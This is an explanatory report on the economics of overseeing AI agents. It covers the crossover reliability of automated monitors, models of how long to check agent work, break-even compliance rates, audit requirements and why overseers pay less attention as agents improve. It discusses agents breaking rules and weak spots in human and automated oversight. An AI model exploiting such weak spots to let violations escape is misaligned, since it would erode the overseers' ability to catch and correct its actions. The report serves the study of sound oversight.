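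A third objection is that better-behaved agents will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that safety rules require oversight now. But a loss of attention matters less when the oversight was already weak. If an overseer's catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's study, the share of violations that escape rises only from 83% to 95%. A 13% cut in the agent's violation rate would offset this.

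Careful overseers have much more to lose. In the worked example, the ideal overseer checks less as violations become rarer. The agent's better compliance therefore saves checking time but doesn't reduce the harm, because about one job in 100 has an uncaught violation whether 18% or 2% of jobs contain one.

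## How unreliable must an automated aid be to do more harm than good?

An automated aid that makes enough mistakes leaves people worse off than having no aid. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call the reliability below which this happens the crossover point. They have estimated it at 65% to 70% correct, based on only a few experiments. Those experiments tested aids that alert people to something, such as cockpit alarms, so the figure is more relevant to automated monitors that flag an AI agent's violations than to the agent itself.

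### Two estimates

Wickens and Dixon published the first estimate in 2007. They collected 35 comparisons, from 20 studies, between people who had an imperfect aid and people who did the same task without one. People could always see the raw data, for example on a gauge, and they knew that the aid made mistakes. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 otherwise. They fitted a straight line to the scores against reliability, which is the share of cases the aid got right. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, reports that reliability explained 41% of the variation in the scores.

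These scores depend on the size of each study, because a tiny difference can be significant in a large study and a big one can fall short in a small study. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with effect sizes, which avoid this problem. They divided the difference in performance with and without the aid by the standard deviation, so a result of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. By their count, Wickens and Dixon had used 16 studies rather than 20. They kept nine, mostly dropping those without a proper comparison group, and added three. The line through the resulting 34 comparisons was:

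effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

An aid is predicted to do more harm than good if it is right less than 65% of the time. The predicted effect is a large benefit (1.05) at 80% and a modest loss (−0.37) at 60%.

Rein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the crossover point by drawing a million random samples from their 34 comparisons, allowing repeats, and fitting a line to each. The 95% interval ran from 39% to 72%, wider than the 63% to 77% they give for Wickens and Dixon's estimate.

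### Why the interval is so wide

Aids of similar reliability had very different effects. Among aids that were 67% reliable, the effect size ranged from 0.07 for air traffic controllers to 3.23 for people doing an artificial search task. Overall, reliability explained only 24% of the variation in effect size.

Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar flight simulations. Without them, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover point, because every remaining effect was zero or positive.

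The aids also did harm only when people had other work to do. In the 19 of 34 comparisons where the aided task was the only task, people always did better with the aid. In the other 15, where people did several tasks at once, they did worse with the aid in nine. All nine come from two studies, so something else about those studies' simulations could be responsible.

Wickens and Dixon likewise found that reliability mattered more when the workload was high. They reasoned that busy people depend more on the aid because they can't check it without neglecting something else. Someone with a single task can check every reading, so a wrong alarm does little damage. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) fits this explanation. People with a single task did better with an aid that was right 85% or 96% of the time. An aid that was right 60% of the time did not help them, but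 they made nearly ideal use of the little information it gave.

### Alarms that miss faults

*Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) tested alarms on both sides of the supposed crossover. In an updated version of the flight simulation from Parasuraman's complacency experiment, 65 students steered with a joystick while watching four engine gauges. They completed three ten-minute rounds, each with 16 engine faults. One group had no alarm. The other four groups had alarms that caught 11, 12, 14 and 15 of the 16 faults, respectively, and never went off when there was no fault.

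The last column of the table follows from the other two if people dealt with every fault that the alarm flagged.

| Faults the alarm caught | Faults caught by person and alarm together | Share of the alarm's misses that the person caught |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 73.2% | – |
| 68.75% | 90.7% | 70% |
| 75% | 92.5% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 93.3% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 95.8% | 33% |

Every group with an alarm caught significantly more faults than the group without one. The four alarm groups did not differ significantly, partly because people made up for the less reliable alarms. People with the least reliable alarm caught unflagged faults at about the same rate as people with no alarm caught faults overall. People with the most reliable alarm caught a third of the unflagged faults, which looks like automation complacency, although each person had only three unflagged faults to find.

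Students with the least reliable alarm made up for its misses by watching the gauges more and more, until they looked at them about as much as students who had no alarm. Their joystick control started as the best of any group but got about 8% worse over the session, while every other group improved. By the last round, all five groups steered about equally well.

This alarm's reliability was just below Wickens and Dixon's crossover point, yet people were no worse off with it than without it. It improved detection but did not free up any attention. Onnasch and colleagues warn that people might not be able to keep up this effort beyond the 30 minutes tested.

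An overseer with a weak monitor could end up in the same position. Suppose a monitor catches 69% of an agent's violations, and the overseer in the worked example still reviews every job for 30 minutes. If the two miss violations independently, the catch rate rises from 92% to 97%, but the overseer saves no time.

### False alarms and misses

Two aids with the same reliability can make opposite mistakes. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a moving target while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. Half of the 80 trials contained a fault. Two imperfect aids were each right 60% of the time, but one aid's errors were all missed faults and the other's were all false alarms. The table shows the students' sensitivity, which is how well they told faults from normal readings.

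| Aid | Faults flagged | False alarms | Students' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 3.20 |
| Misses faults | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 2.61 |
| Raises false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 2.04 |

Students whose aid raised false alarms did significantly worse than those with no aid. They agreed with 35% of the false alarms, although the researchers had told them which kind of mistake to expect. In the group whose aid missed faults, students caught 95% of the faults it missed, and their sensitivity was not significantly lower than that of students with no aid.

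In theory, false alarms should only make people slower to respond when an alarm sounds, and misses should only make them watch the gauge more when the alarm is silent, at the expense of their other work. Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms had both effects. Students tracked the target less well even while the alarm was silent, although this aid never missed a fault, so its silence was safe to trust. False alarms may have lowered their trust in the aid as a whole.

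An alert that gives more false alarms but misses less can also be the better choice. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. The alert was right 75% of the time in both experiments, with ten misses and ten false alarms in the first and four misses and 16 false alarms in the second. Pilots responded less readily to the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better.

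The two results may differ because one aid gave false alarms more often. The aid that harmed the students' performance sounded in 80% of the trials that had no fault, while the pilots' second alert sounded for 47% of the aircraft that posed no threat. The tasks also differed, so neither experiment shows which kind of mistake is worse in general.

### Why people keep using a poor aid

A person who can see the raw data could ignore a poor aid and do as well as before. But Wickens and Colcombe point out that people may keep depending on an aid below the crossover point, even when they would do better without it.

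People don't necessarily overrate an automated aid's reliability. In Onnasch and colleagues' experiment, students with the least reliable alarm estimated its reliability at 67% on average, close to the true 68.75%. Students with the most reliable alarm underrated it, estimating 87% when the true figure was 93.75%.

A more likely reason is that using the aid frees time for other work. In Schuler's own experiments, people used an imperfect aid to look for threats in images while also doing a tracking task. They accepted less accurate detection so they could give more attention to tracking. Someone who scored only detection could mistake this trade-off for misplaced trust.

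People can also overcorrect for an unreliable aid. Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Wickens and others with an aid that was right 60% of the time and erred by missing faults. People with the aid watched the gauges more than people without one, but were worse at detecting faults.

How people respond to an unreliable alarm depends a lot on whether they can check it. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and others (2014) in a simulated chemical plant. When most alarms were false and people could not check them, many people ignored a large share of them. People ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them, even if checking took extra effort. But when the researchers increased their other work, people began to ignore alarms again.

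Schuler also pooled results from earlier experiments in which people had a second task. People checked an aid's verdicts more often when it was less reliable. They seemed to respond more strongly to misses than to false alarms, though the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.08). This meta-analysis covers how people use an aid rather than whether they do better with it, so it does not change the crossover estimates.

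### What counts as correct

An aid's reliability also depends on how many easy cases the researcher includes. The FAA commissioned its meta-analysis to decide whether a program called Conflict Probe was accurate enough for controllers' main radar screens. The program warns up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close.

Rein and colleagues used recorded traffic from the Washington area, with flight times shifted to create conflicts. About 17,000 pairs of aircraft passed within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. A pair counted as a conflict if the aircraft came within 5 miles and 1,000 feet of each other. At its best settings, the program was right about 96% of the pairs, above the 65% criterion. But many of these pairs were so far apart that no controller would have worried about them. When the researchers left out every pair for which the program had correctly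 given no warning, its best score was 19%, below the criterion.

The 65% criterion has the same problem, because the meta-analysis combined studies that counted correct silences differently. Some studies counted none, while in others correct silences made up as much as 95% of the cases.

The automated monitor described earlier catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of clean jobs. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of 1,000 jobs, the monitor catches 16 violations, misses four, raises 98 false alarms and correctly passes 882 jobs.

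| Clean jobs included in the count | Correct verdicts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| All 980 | 898 of 1,000 | 90% |
| The 200 that look most like violations, including all the false alarms | 118 of 220 | 54% |
| Only the 98 false alarms | 16 of 118 | 14% |

The monitor passes or fails the 65% criterion depending on the row. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 98% by the first method.

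The FAA later tested Conflict Probe with eight controllers, but in many of the runs technical problems made its alerts less reliable than the researchers had intended. *Evaluations of Conflict Probe Alert Reliability Requirements* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) reports that controllers still performed better with the program on their main screens. However, the controllers found it distracting to get so many yellow alerts, which warn of less certain conflicts.

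### Weighing the mistakes

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose a more general rule that compares expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Applying it requires knowing how often each misses failures and raises false alarms, how common failures are, and how much good or harm each right or wrong decision does.

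If only mistakes have a cost, the expected cost per job is:

*q*(1 − *s*) × cost of a miss + (1 − *q*)*f* × cost of a false alarm

Here *q* is the violation rate, *s* the catch rate and *f* the share of clean jobs wrongly flagged. The option with the lower expected cost is better. Reliability cannot replace this calculation because it weights misses and false alarms equally.

The table applies the rule to the worked example at a violation rate of 2%, and adds the time people spend checking. A missed violation takes up 1,200 more minutes than one that someone catches and repairs. The assumptions are that a person who spends about 8 minutes checking each job catches half of the violations and raises no false alarms, and that a person takes 24 minutes to review each of the monitor's flags and always judges it correctly.

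| Method | Reliability of the first verdict | Violations missed per 1,000 jobs | Checking time per job | Total cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every job | 98% | 20 | 0 minutes | 24 minutes |
| A person checks every job | 99% | 10 | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |
| A person checks only the jobs that the monitor flags | 90% | 4 | 3 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

The monitor is the least reliable aid but takes the least time overall, because its many false alarms take little time compared with what the violations it catches would take if missed. If a missed violation took only 60 minutes more than a caught one, using the monitor would take 3 minutes per job and accepting every job would take 1.2. The monitor is worth using only if this difference is above 171 minutes.

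### Do these figures apply to AI agents?

A manager cannot compare an agent's compliance rate with the 65% criterion, because the criterion comes from aids that give advice while the person still does the task. A pilot who distrusts an alarm can look at the gauge, but someone who distrusts an agent's finished work must review or redo it, and the agent may already have sent the email or made the payment. An agent could therefore do more harm than good even if it is right far more than 70% of the time. But an agent also does work that an alarm does not, so it could be worth using even below the criterion. The break-even compliance rate depends on how much time the agent saves and how much harm its violations do.

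As with Conflict Probe, the comparison also depends on whether compliance is counted per action or per job, because the per-action rate is higher. If an agent's lapses are independent, it would have to comply in 97.9% of its actions to complete 65% of its 20-action jobs without a violation.

A monitor that flags suspected violations for a person to examine is much more like the aids in these experiments. But an overseer may need half an hour to check an agent's record, while checking a gauge takes seconds. Each false alarm would therefore take far more time from other work, which would raise the crossover point.

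The crossover point also depends on how well people do without the aid. Rein and colleagues suggest that experienced controllers, who already perform well, might do worse even with an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time. People who perform badly alone should benefit from a less reliable aid. Students without an alarm caught 73% of engine faults, but the testers in Anthropic's study refused only 14% of dangerous commands. A monitor that caught 60% of such commands would greatly improve on the testers' performance, as long as its false alarms did not delay too much work.

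## At what compliance rate does delegating to an agent stop paying?

In the worked example, delegating a job costs less than doing it by hand if the agent completes more than about 85% of jobs without a violation and the overseer checks its work as efficiently as possible. If the overseer barely checks, the agent must comply in more than 95% of jobs for delegation to cost less. Once compliance exceeds 99%, checking costs more than it saves. These figures come from applying Lijo's model of checking to the example, and they change a great deal with the overseer's skill and the harm caused by a violation the overseer misses.

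### How long to check a job

The model counts every minute that a delegated job costs, including minutes that other people spend later. The overseer spends *P* minutes on instructions and *V* minutes on checking. The catch rate follows the same search formula as before:

*s* = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the mean time it takes to find a violation. Repairing a violation takes *R* minutes, and missing one costs *c* minutes. At a violation rate of *q*, the expected total is

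total cost = *P* + *V* + *q*[*sR* + (1 − *s*)*c*]

In the worked example, *P* is 6, κ is 12, *R* is 60 and *c* is 1,260. The example doesn't count the agent's 30 minutes of work, because the overseer does something else in the meantime.

The first minute of checking saves about (*q*/κ)(*c* − *R*) minutes, and each further minute saves less. The no-check threshold is the violation rate at which the first minute exactly breaks even:

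*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*) = 12/1,200 = 1%

Above that rate, further checking stops paying for itself after

*V** = κ ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes.

The catch rate at that point is 1 − *q*†/*q*, so a violation goes undetected in a share *q*† of all jobs, however often the agent breaks its rules. A tenfold fall in the violation rate saves 12 ln 10, or about 28, minutes of checking per job, as long as the rate stays above the threshold. Lijo concludes that in this range a better model reduces checking time but not the share of jobs with an undetected violation.

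### The break-even point

With ideal checking and a violation rate above 1%, the total cost in the worked example is

6 + 12 ln(*q*/0.01) + 60(*q* − 0.01) + 12.6 minutes.

The four terms are the instructions, the checking, the repair of violations the overseer catches, and the loss from the 1% that escape (1,260 × 0.01). When *q* is at or below 1%, the overseer doesn't check, and the total is 6 + 1,260*q*.

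| Violation rate | Checking (minutes) | Repairs (minutes) | Escaped violations (minutes) | Total with instructions (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 12.3 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 12.6 | 18.6 |
| 2% | 8.3 | 0.6 | 12.6 | 27.5 |
| 5% | 19.3 | 2.4 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| 10% | 27.6 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 51.6 |
| 15.4% | 32.8 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 60.0 |
| 18% | 34.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 63.5 |

Delegation stops saving time at a violation rate of about 15.4%, where the total time reaches the 60 minutes that the job takes by hand. The agent therefore has to comply in about 85% of jobs to break even. If each job takes 20 actions and violations are independent, that requires complying in 99.2% of actions. An agent that complies in 99% of its actions breaks a rule in 18% of jobs, which is slightly above the break-even rate.

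On the handbook test, the best models passed 52.3% of runs, well below 85%. However, a missing spreadsheet column also fails a run, and that would rarely make anyone lose 21 hours.

The overseer of the 18% agent would probably think delegation was working, because they spend about 51 minutes per job on instructions, checking and repairs, 9 minutes less than doing the job by hand. Whoever deals with the escaped violations spends the other 12.6 minutes.

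A manager who doesn't know how large a loss an escaped violation causes can work out the break-even loss instead. Lijo divides the time workers save by the extra errors that get through, which gives the loss per error at which the tool stops being worthwhile. For the 18% agent, 9.1 minutes divided by 1% is about 910 minutes, so this way of working is worthwhile only if an escaped violation causes a loss of less than about 15 hours.

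Lijo makes the same calculation for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and others, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those given GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. Using the AI therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

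### When the assumptions fail

The 85% figure assumes that the overseer knows the agent's true violation rate, searches steadily for the planned time, never rejects a clean job and makes no new mistakes when repairing one. It also assumes that people never break a rule when they do the job by hand. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Where the overseer can still choose how long to check, they choose the best duration for the new conditions, given what they believe about the agent.

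| Change to the worked example | Break-even compliance per job | Per action, over 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99.2% |
| People also break a rule in 1% of jobs done by hand | 74% | 98.5% |
| The overseer stops checking at the first violation | 81% | 98.9% |
| The overseer thinks the agent breaks rules half as often as it does | 87% | 99.3% |
| The overseer wrongly redoes 10% of clean jobs | 88% | 99.4% |
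| The overseer looks in the right place in only 56% of jobs | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| The overseer spends 3 minutes and catches 13.6% of violations | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| The overseer doesn't check | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| The overseer waits while the agent works | 97.6% | 99.9% |

Allowing for human error lowers the break-even compliance rate the most. If people break a rule in 1% of the jobs they do by hand and nobody notices, a manual job effectively takes 72.6 minutes, and an agent that complies in 74% of jobs can match it. If repairs go wrong equally often, the agent has to comply in about 77%. Few employers know how often their staff break rules, so they may be holding an agent to a standard that their staff would not meet.

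A three-minute check is hardly better than none if the reviewer has the same 13.6% catch rate as the testers in Anthropic's study, because it lowers the break-even compliance rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study looked in the right place only 56% of the time. For delegation to be worthwhile, an overseer with that accuracy needs an agent that complies in 95% of jobs, even if they otherwise search as efficiently as the ideal overseer.

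Misjudging the agent's violation rate also adds to the total cost. An overseer who believes the rate is *m* times lower than it is checks too little, which Lijo shows adds κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes, provided the overseer still does some checking. In the worked example, underestimating the rate tenfold adds 80 minutes per job, while overestimating it tenfold adds 17. An overseer who is unsure of the rate should therefore err towards a higher estimate.

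The model allows for at most one violation that matters in each job. Real violations tend to occur together in the same job, which can help an overseer who redoes any faulty job from scratch, since finding one violation is enough. But an overseer who repairs violations one by one may miss some of them.

Searches may not follow the exponential formula either. Lijo tried two other patterns, in which the chance of finding a remaining error rises or falls during the search. The share of errors that escaped then varied, and checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate. But workers who trusted the AI too much still never took longer or let fewer errors through.

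### Harder searches and larger losses

The thresholds depend most on how long a violation takes to find and how much harm it does if it goes undetected. Each cell of the next table gives the range of compliance rates per job at which delegating with ideal checking is cheapest. Below that range it is cheapest to do the job by hand, and above it to delegate without checking.

| Mean time to find a violation | An escaped violation costs 6 hours | 21 hours | 101 hours |
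|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 52% to 98% | 63% to 99.5% | 75% to 99.9% |
| 12 minutes | 70% to 96% | 85% to 99% | 95% to 99.8% |
| 24 minutes | 82% to 92% | 94% to 98% | 98.7% to 99.6% |

Cutting the search time from 12 minutes to 6 lowers the break-even point in the 21-hour column from 85% to 63%, so making violations easier to find can matter more than making them rarer. The shorter search also halves the share of jobs in which a violation goes undetected, because that share equals the no-check threshold.

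The longer it takes to find a violation, the narrower the range of compliance rates in which checking is worthwhile. If a violation causes a loss of 21 hours, that range disappears once finding it takes more than about 51 minutes. People should then either do the job by hand or delegate it without checking and accept the losses.

A firm also needs a separate threshold for each kind of job. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which tests AI models on workflows in regulated firms, reports that one open model was right 92.7% of the time overall but only 31.9% when reconciling accounts. These are accuracy rates, not compliance rates, but a firm that compared only the average with an 85% threshold would wrongly delegate account reconciliation.

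### Why people switch abruptly

People may switch directly from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much of the work to delegate and how hard to check it. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the job by hand and how reliably they find the AI's errors. In the model, the best choice is always to do everything by hand, delegate everything and check it, or delegate everything without checking.

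The overseer delegates either all of the work or none of it because, for any given checking effort, every delegated job brings the same gain or loss. In the worked example, at a violation rate of 15%, delegation with ideal checking saves half a minute compared with manual work, so the overseer should delegate every job and check each for over half an hour. At 16%, delegation loses nearly a minute, and this small change is enough that the overseer should delegate nothing.

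In the worked example, the ideal checking time shrinks smoothly to zero as the violation rate falls to 1%. The change is abrupt if checking requires set-up time. Suppose an overseer needs 5 minutes to open and understand the agent's record before they have any chance of finding a violation. They should then check nothing until the violation rate passes about 2.2%, and spend more than 14 minutes on each job as soon as it does.

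Lijo saw an abrupt switch in an experiment with AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial briefs that each contained nine figures, and Lijo had put one wrong figure into some of them. The instructions gave the true error rate and counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

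In 96% of 120 reviews, the reviewer looked up either every figure or none. At an error rate of 2%, reviewers looked up nothing in three-quarters of the reviews, while at 10% or higher they always looked up every figure. Partial checks would have helped, since a single lookup found about a third of the errors.

The reviewer was equally all-or-nothing when its instructions gave the wrong error rate. When 30% of briefs contained an error but the instructions said 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. It let none through when the instructions gave the true rate. The experiment used one AI model following the costs in its instructions, so it is weak evidence of how people would behave.

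Huang and colleagues also show that a more capable AI can leave an employer worse off, even if workers are rational and attentive, because a worker usually bears less of the loss than the employer. Suppose the overseer in the worked example bears only a tenth of the loss from an escaped violation, or 126 minutes. For this overseer, checking is worthwhile only above a violation rate of 18%, and delegating is worthwhile up to about 50%.

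Now suppose the agent's violation rate drops from 51% to 49%. The overseer switches from doing every job by hand to delegating every job, checks each for 12 minutes, and lets a violation through in 18% of them. Counting the overseer's time and the full loss from violations, the employer now loses the equivalent of about 265 minutes per job, up from 60. The same can happen when the overseer gets better at checking, if the improvement is enough to make delegation attractive to the overseer but too small to protect the employer.

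The switch to delegation becomes gradual if each further share of delegated work costs the worker more than the last. When Huang and colleagues add such a cost, the three ways of working remain, but the worker delegates only part of the work over a middle range of abilities.

The researchers illustrate the model with data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases without AI and in 15 with it. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. Using AI cut the clinician's time per case by about a third, but by the model's formulas, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The two-case difference between reading with and without AI could easily be chance, and the researchers present the exercise as a demonstration of how to fit the model rather than a test of it.

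### How long experts take to review AI work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured review time on 220 office tasks from 44 occupations. Experts said the tasks took them 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a model's work took experts 109 minutes. If they reviewed everything, even a perfect model that worked instantly could make them at most about 3.7 times faster (404/109).

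The researchers estimated the time for a simple way of working, in which the expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task by hand if the result is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + 109 + (1 − *w*) × 404 minutes

Here *w* is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to an expert's.

| Model | Graders preferred the model's work | Speed-up counting only the model's time | Speed-up with review and redoing |
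|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

For a model as fast as GPT-5, delegation breaks even under the formula when *w* is about 28%. This is far below the 85% in the worked example, mainly because the formula assumes that reviewers miss nothing. If the overseer in the worked example caught every violation in a fixed 30-minute check, delegation would break even at 60% compliance. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

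In other ways their estimate is too pessimistic, because an expert may be able to use work that a grader would not have preferred. When other experts rated GPT-5's work on the tasks it had lost, they called about 29% of it bad or catastrophic and most of the rest at least usable. If experts had to redo only that 29%, the speed-up would be about 2.2 times instead of 1.12. Lijo puts the speed-up for GPT-5 between 1.1 and 3.6 times, depending on how much work a rejected draft needs, from none to a full redo.

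The review time may also be overestimated, since the graders compared two or more pieces of work rather than checking one. Newer models should have less of their work rejected, although they still fall short of a professional standard on some jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

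### Timing developers with and without AI

Researchers can also test whether AI saves time by timing people with and without it, which doesn't require measuring violations. The best-known such trial is by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In early 2025, it randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 programming tasks that 16 experienced developers had chosen from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

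The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), they predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24% and still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%. An overseer could therefore keep delegating to an agent whose compliance rate is below the break-even point and sincerely report that it saves time.

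The estimated slowdown depends on the method of analysis. Lijo reanalyzed METR's data and found that AI made the typical task 19% slower but added 24% to the total hours, because task times varied more with AI. When the analysis uses a more cautious method to account for the small number of developers, the margin of error around the 19% just includes zero. The data are also consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

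These results are now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) describes a second study, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Those were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

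In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared only these two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working by hand.

Extra work for the next person can also cancel out the time that one person saves. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms to compare earlier adopters of AI tools with later adopters and non-adopters. Coding agents increased the number of code changes that developers submitted for review by 23%, but the number of finished pieces of work did not rise detectably, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

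Chen and Stratton trace the gap to review, which took longer, produced more comments and sent more changes back for revision. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a similar problem at a company that told its developers to double their output. They nearly did so after ten months, but by then there was more code than reviewers could handle.

None of these studies measured how often the AI broke a rule or what the errors cost later, so they cannot confirm the 85% figure. They do support the model's assumption that checking takes up much of the time AI saves.

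### When can checking stop?

An overseer should stop checking only if the violation rate is below the no-check threshold, and the only way to find out is to audit jobs. If the true rate were *q*, a run of *k* audits would all come out clean with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *q*†, the overseer needs enough clean audits to make that probability 5% or less at *q*†. The required number is

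*k* = ln 20/−ln(1 − *q*†) ≈ 3/*q*†

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. For the worked example's threshold of 1%, the exact number is 299. If an escaped violation cost 101 hours, the threshold would be 0.2% and the number about 1,500.

These audits must be far more thorough than an ordinary check. An auditor who spends 36 minutes on each job still misses 5% of violations, and would need 314 clean audits, or 188 hours of work, to make up for those misses. An overseer who had been spending 8 minutes on each job would recover the extra time only after more than 1,000 further jobs.

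A good agent can easily fail the test. If its true violation rate is 0.5%, half the threshold, it has only a 22% chance of 299 clean audits in a row. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%. One violation doesn't prove that the agent is above the threshold, but the overseer then needs about 470 audits in total, with no second violation, to reach the same confidence.

At lower stakes, the number of audits can be manageable. In Lijo's experiment, about 67 briefs without an error were enough to meet the 4.5% threshold. Claude Haiku 5.5 made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so the review could have stopped. Having Sonnet 5.5 check Haiku's drafts cost more than twice as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and the checks corrected nothing.

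Clean audits are evidence of compliance only for the kind of job and the conditions in which the overseer collected them. An overseer who stopped checking after 299 clean audits in a quiet month would have no warning if compliance collapsed under deadline pressure, as it did in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment.

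## Why does it cost more to keep people attentive as the agent improves?

The better an agent follows its rules, the more jobs an overseer has to check to find each violation. The average checking time per violation caught is

checking time / (*q* × *s*)

In the worked example, a 30-minute check catches about 92% of violations. Catching one violation therefore takes about 5.4 hours of checking if 10% of jobs contain a violation, and about 54 hours if 1% do. Missing one loses only 21 hours.

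An ideal overseer who bore the whole loss from violations would spend less time checking each job as violations became rarer, and never more than 20 hours per violation caught. Most employees bear little of the loss, so an employer has to give them another reason to check. Using pay to do this can become very expensive as violations become rarer, and employees' attention will still sometimes lapse however much they are paid.

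### Paying for correct work

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. If pay depends on correct output, checking an agent that is nearly always right hardly changes what a worker earns. Cachon explains in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that workers rationally put in less effort because a careful review is unlikely to find an error.

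Suppose the employer in the worked example can't see whether the overseer checks, and pays a bonus for every job that turns out to be free of violations. Suppose also that the overseer either checks for the full 30 minutes or not at all, and that the employer pays for repairs separately. Checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by *q* × *s*, so the bonus must be worth at least the checking time divided by *q* × *s*. That minimum is again 5.4 hours' pay at a 10% violation rate and 54 hours' pay at 1%, but the employer now owes it for nearly every job. If the overseer could stop partway, the bonus would have to be about 244 hours' pay at 1% to make the thirtieth minute worthwhile.

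The bonus is this large because pay can't fall below zero. A fine of 54 hours' pay for each missed violation would give the same incentive, and an overseer who checked every job would lose less than 3 minutes' pay per job on average. But few employees could afford even one such fine.

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways a rational employer might respond: limit or delay the use of AI, let it run unchecked, or choose a less reliable system. In the worked example, the bonus always makes delegation cost more than doing the job by hand. An employer with no other way to motivate checking would have the job done by hand until the agent complied in about 96% of jobs, then delegate it without checks. With ideal checking, delegation would have been worthwhile once the agent complied in 85% of jobs.

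A less reliable agent can be cheaper when every job must be checked, for example because a regulator requires it. Cutting the violation rate from 10% to 1% raises the bonus by about 49 hours' pay per job but prevents an escaped violation in only 0.7% of jobs. The better agent is worth its extra cost only if an escaped violation causes a loss of more than about 6,600 hours' pay.

Bonuses can be smaller if workers know where errors are likely, so Bastani and Cachon favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If an agent's 2% violation rate came entirely from a recognizable tenth of its jobs, the rate in those jobs would be 20%. The employer could then offer a bonus of 2.7 hours' pay on those jobs alone, instead of 27 hours' pay on every job. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) likewise found that people put in less effort when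 an AI's prediction was confident, and that the best policy was to automate those cases and leave the uncertain ones to people.

A field experiment supports the claim that people put in less effort when the AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and rewarded them for performing well. Recruiters who received better AI recommendations spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately than those who received worse recommendations. The more experienced recruiters accounted for this difference.

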